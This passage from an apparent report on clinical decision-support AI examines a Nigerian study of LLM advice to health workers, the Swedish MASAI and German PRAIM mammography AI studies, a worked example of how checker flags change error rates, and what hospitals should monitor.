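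5. Once the results were in, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was the revised one.

Someone who reviews notes can check only whether the plan fits what the health worker wrote down. Suppose a woman with a cough has also lost a lot of weight, but the health worker never asks about her weight. The note describes a simple cough, the plan treats a simple cough, and the reviewer finds no mistake. The model reads the same note, so it misses the weight loss too. A physician who has talked to the woman knows about the weight loss and will mark both the health worker's plan and the model's plan as wrong. Burden and colleagues' study of curbside consultations likewise had a second physician examine the patient.

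After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and in 95% of cases they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the revised plans, which was not statistically significant. Both before and after the advice, 43% of plans lacked a needed diagnosis. The share lacking a needed medicine fell 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests with little clinical use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

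For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written record.

| Who rated the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 63% | −15.8 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |

If Abaluck and colleagues had used only the academic reviewers, they would have reported a clear success. The gap between these reviewers and the physicians on site is only suggestive, because the comparison covered just 59 patients and the researchers had picked cases with serious errors or large changes. The academic reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given more weight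 to future strokes, while the physicians on site may have known that a patient would not keep taking the pills.

The laboratory results are harder to dispute. After the model's advice, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, and one of those patients had malaria. The advice therefore changed which tests they ordered but led them to find little more disease. The results also show that the physicians are an imperfect standard, since they did not order a test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia.

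Incomplete notes explain only part of the failure. Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's own description of each patient along with the health worker's plan. The model's advice on tests came somewhat closer to the physician's orders, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

The health workers did not filter the advice well either. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations, and it labeled about 53% as bringing the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second.

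Two features of the study limit how far it applies to Penda. The health workers did not treat anyone in the study, so they may have taken the exercise less seriously than a real visit. They also had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. For such patients, advice from a model may be a poor substitute for a referral.

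### Breast screening

Mammography screening is better suited to a trial than primary care. Radiologists answer one question about each woman, programmes screen hundreds of thousands of women a year, and missed cancers tend to appear later in the records. As a result, there is evidence from actual screening for the kind of arrangement that Dvijotham and colleagues could only simulate with CoDoC.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. Scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and a score of 10 to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of examinations went to one radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the control group,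 two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of about 460,000 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but each could choose to use software with two kinds of AI help. The software labels the least suspicious examinations "normal" and provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%: if the radiologist reads the images and finds nothing, an alert then marks the suspicious area and prompts another look. Because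 the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result, the safety net should limit automation bias.

The table combines the results of both studies. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the Swedish detection and workload figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the recall rates, which come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

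| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No data yet | No data yet |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | | Not compared | |

Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, so these cancers are the best available count of what screening missed. The trial shows that their rate is unlikely to be more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance. That result is important because nine in ten women have one reader instead of two. A headline from AusDoc, a news site for doctors, said AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show a reduction.

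Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction in interval cancers would be about 0.6 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have been found later at a more dangerous stage, so finding them early helps. Others might never have harmed the woman, and those would be overdiagnosed. Rates of advanced cancer in later rounds would help distinguish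 these two kinds.

The same question arises in Germany. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always progress.

The safety net shows how an alert works in practice. The counts come from the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software.

| What happened | Examinations |
|---|---|
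| The AI found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist had found nothing and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The centre recalled the woman | 541 |
| She had breast cancer | 204 |

About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, twice the rate for all recalls with AI support. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labeled "normal".

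PRAIM was not randomized, and radiologists' habits distorted the comparison. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the AI group had the higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the correction being right. They also calculate that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the workload would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, but the study did not test this on patients.

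### What a flag achieves

A worked example makes the Penda and Nigerian results easier to interpret. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 500 of 10,000 visits. A checker catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other visits. Clinicians act on 60% of the correct flags, and 5% of the wrong flags lead them to make a new error.

| | Visits | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 500 | 400 | 240 errors corrected |
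| No serious error | 9,500 | 950 | 48 errors created |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags (about 30%) are right, because most visits contain no serious error. Errors fall from 500 to 308. Of those 308, 100 had no flag, 160 had a correct flag that the clinician ignored, and 48 are new.

The benefit depends heavily on how well clinicians tell right flags from wrong ones. If wrong flags misled clinicians 25% of the time instead of 5%, the checker would cause about as many errors as it corrected. The health workers in Kano followed 37% of the helpful recommendations and 34% of the unhelpful ones. At those rates, clinicians would correct 148 errors and accept 323 wrong flags. Not every accepted wrong flag causes a serious error, but the total number of serious errors could easily be higher than with no checker.

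A stricter checker might do as well with less work. Suppose it catches 60% of the errors but wrongly flags 3% of the other visits. It raises 585 flags, and more than half are correct. If clinicians trust it more as a result and act on 80% of the correct flags, they still correct 240 errors and create 14. Penda made a similar change when early versions raised too many red flags about details missing from the patient's history.

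A trial can also miss a real benefit. In the example, the original checker reduces serious errors by 192 per 10,000 visits. If one serious error in 20 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, there would be about ten fewer failures per 10,000 visits, lowering a failure rate of 2.0% to 1.9%. Detecting this would take about 600,000 patients. A single hospital cannot run such a trial, so it has to track the steps between consultation and patient outcomes.

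### What to log

The software can record most of what a hospital needs, but physicians have to judge samples of the cases.

| Measure | In the example | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | Flags in 13.5% of visits | Count flags or referrals each week |
| Changed decisions, by direction | 240 better, 48 worse | Save the decision before and after each flag, and have physicians compare a sample |
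| Correct flags ignored | 160 of 400 | Have physicians judge a sample of the flags that changed nothing |
| Missed referrals | 100 in 8,650 unflagged visits | Have physicians judge a random sample of unflagged visits |
| Delay | None assumed | Record when the flag appeared, when someone answered it and when treatment started |

A sudden change in the consultation rate suggests that the patients, the equipment or the software has changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites that did not influence care. The data there differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. Running a system silently first, as Penda also did, lets a hospital discover such differences before any patient depends on the system.

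Counting how often consultation changes a decision is not enough, because the health workers in Kano changed more than half of their prescriptions with almost no benefit. Reviewers should judge the original and revised decisions without knowing which came first. For some of the cases, the reviewer should also examine the patient, since the notes can be misleading. This is expensive, but a few dozen such cases could reveal a gap as large as the one in Kano.

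The share of visits left in red, Penda's measure of ignored flags, is easy to calculate but counts every flag as correct. Physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red flag on the diagnosis. Ranking clinicians by their share of red visits, as Penda did, also gives them a reason to reword the note until the light turns green. A hospital should check whether a sample of the flags were correct before it blames anyone for ignoring them.

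**Missed referrals.** Without a random sample of unflagged visits, the hospital in the example would see 400 correct flags but could not tell whether the checker was catching 80% of 500 errors or 40% of 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged visits, physicians would find about 12 serious errors in the first case and 69 in the second. A sample of 100 would usually reveal a gap that wide (about one error against seven), but it could not reliably distinguish 80% from 70% (about one error against two). In Penda's ratings, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits with a green light on the diagnosis, which shows why unflagged visits need checking. For the choice of tests, they found errors about equally often whether the light was red, yellow or green, so its color didn't help clinicians identify those errors.

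Penda found that its checker slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and that advice was of little use if it arrived after the patient had left the room. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. A human consultant takes much longer, and the average wait can look acceptable even when a few patients wait for hours. The hospital should review the longest waits separately and check whether any of those patients had an urgent condition.
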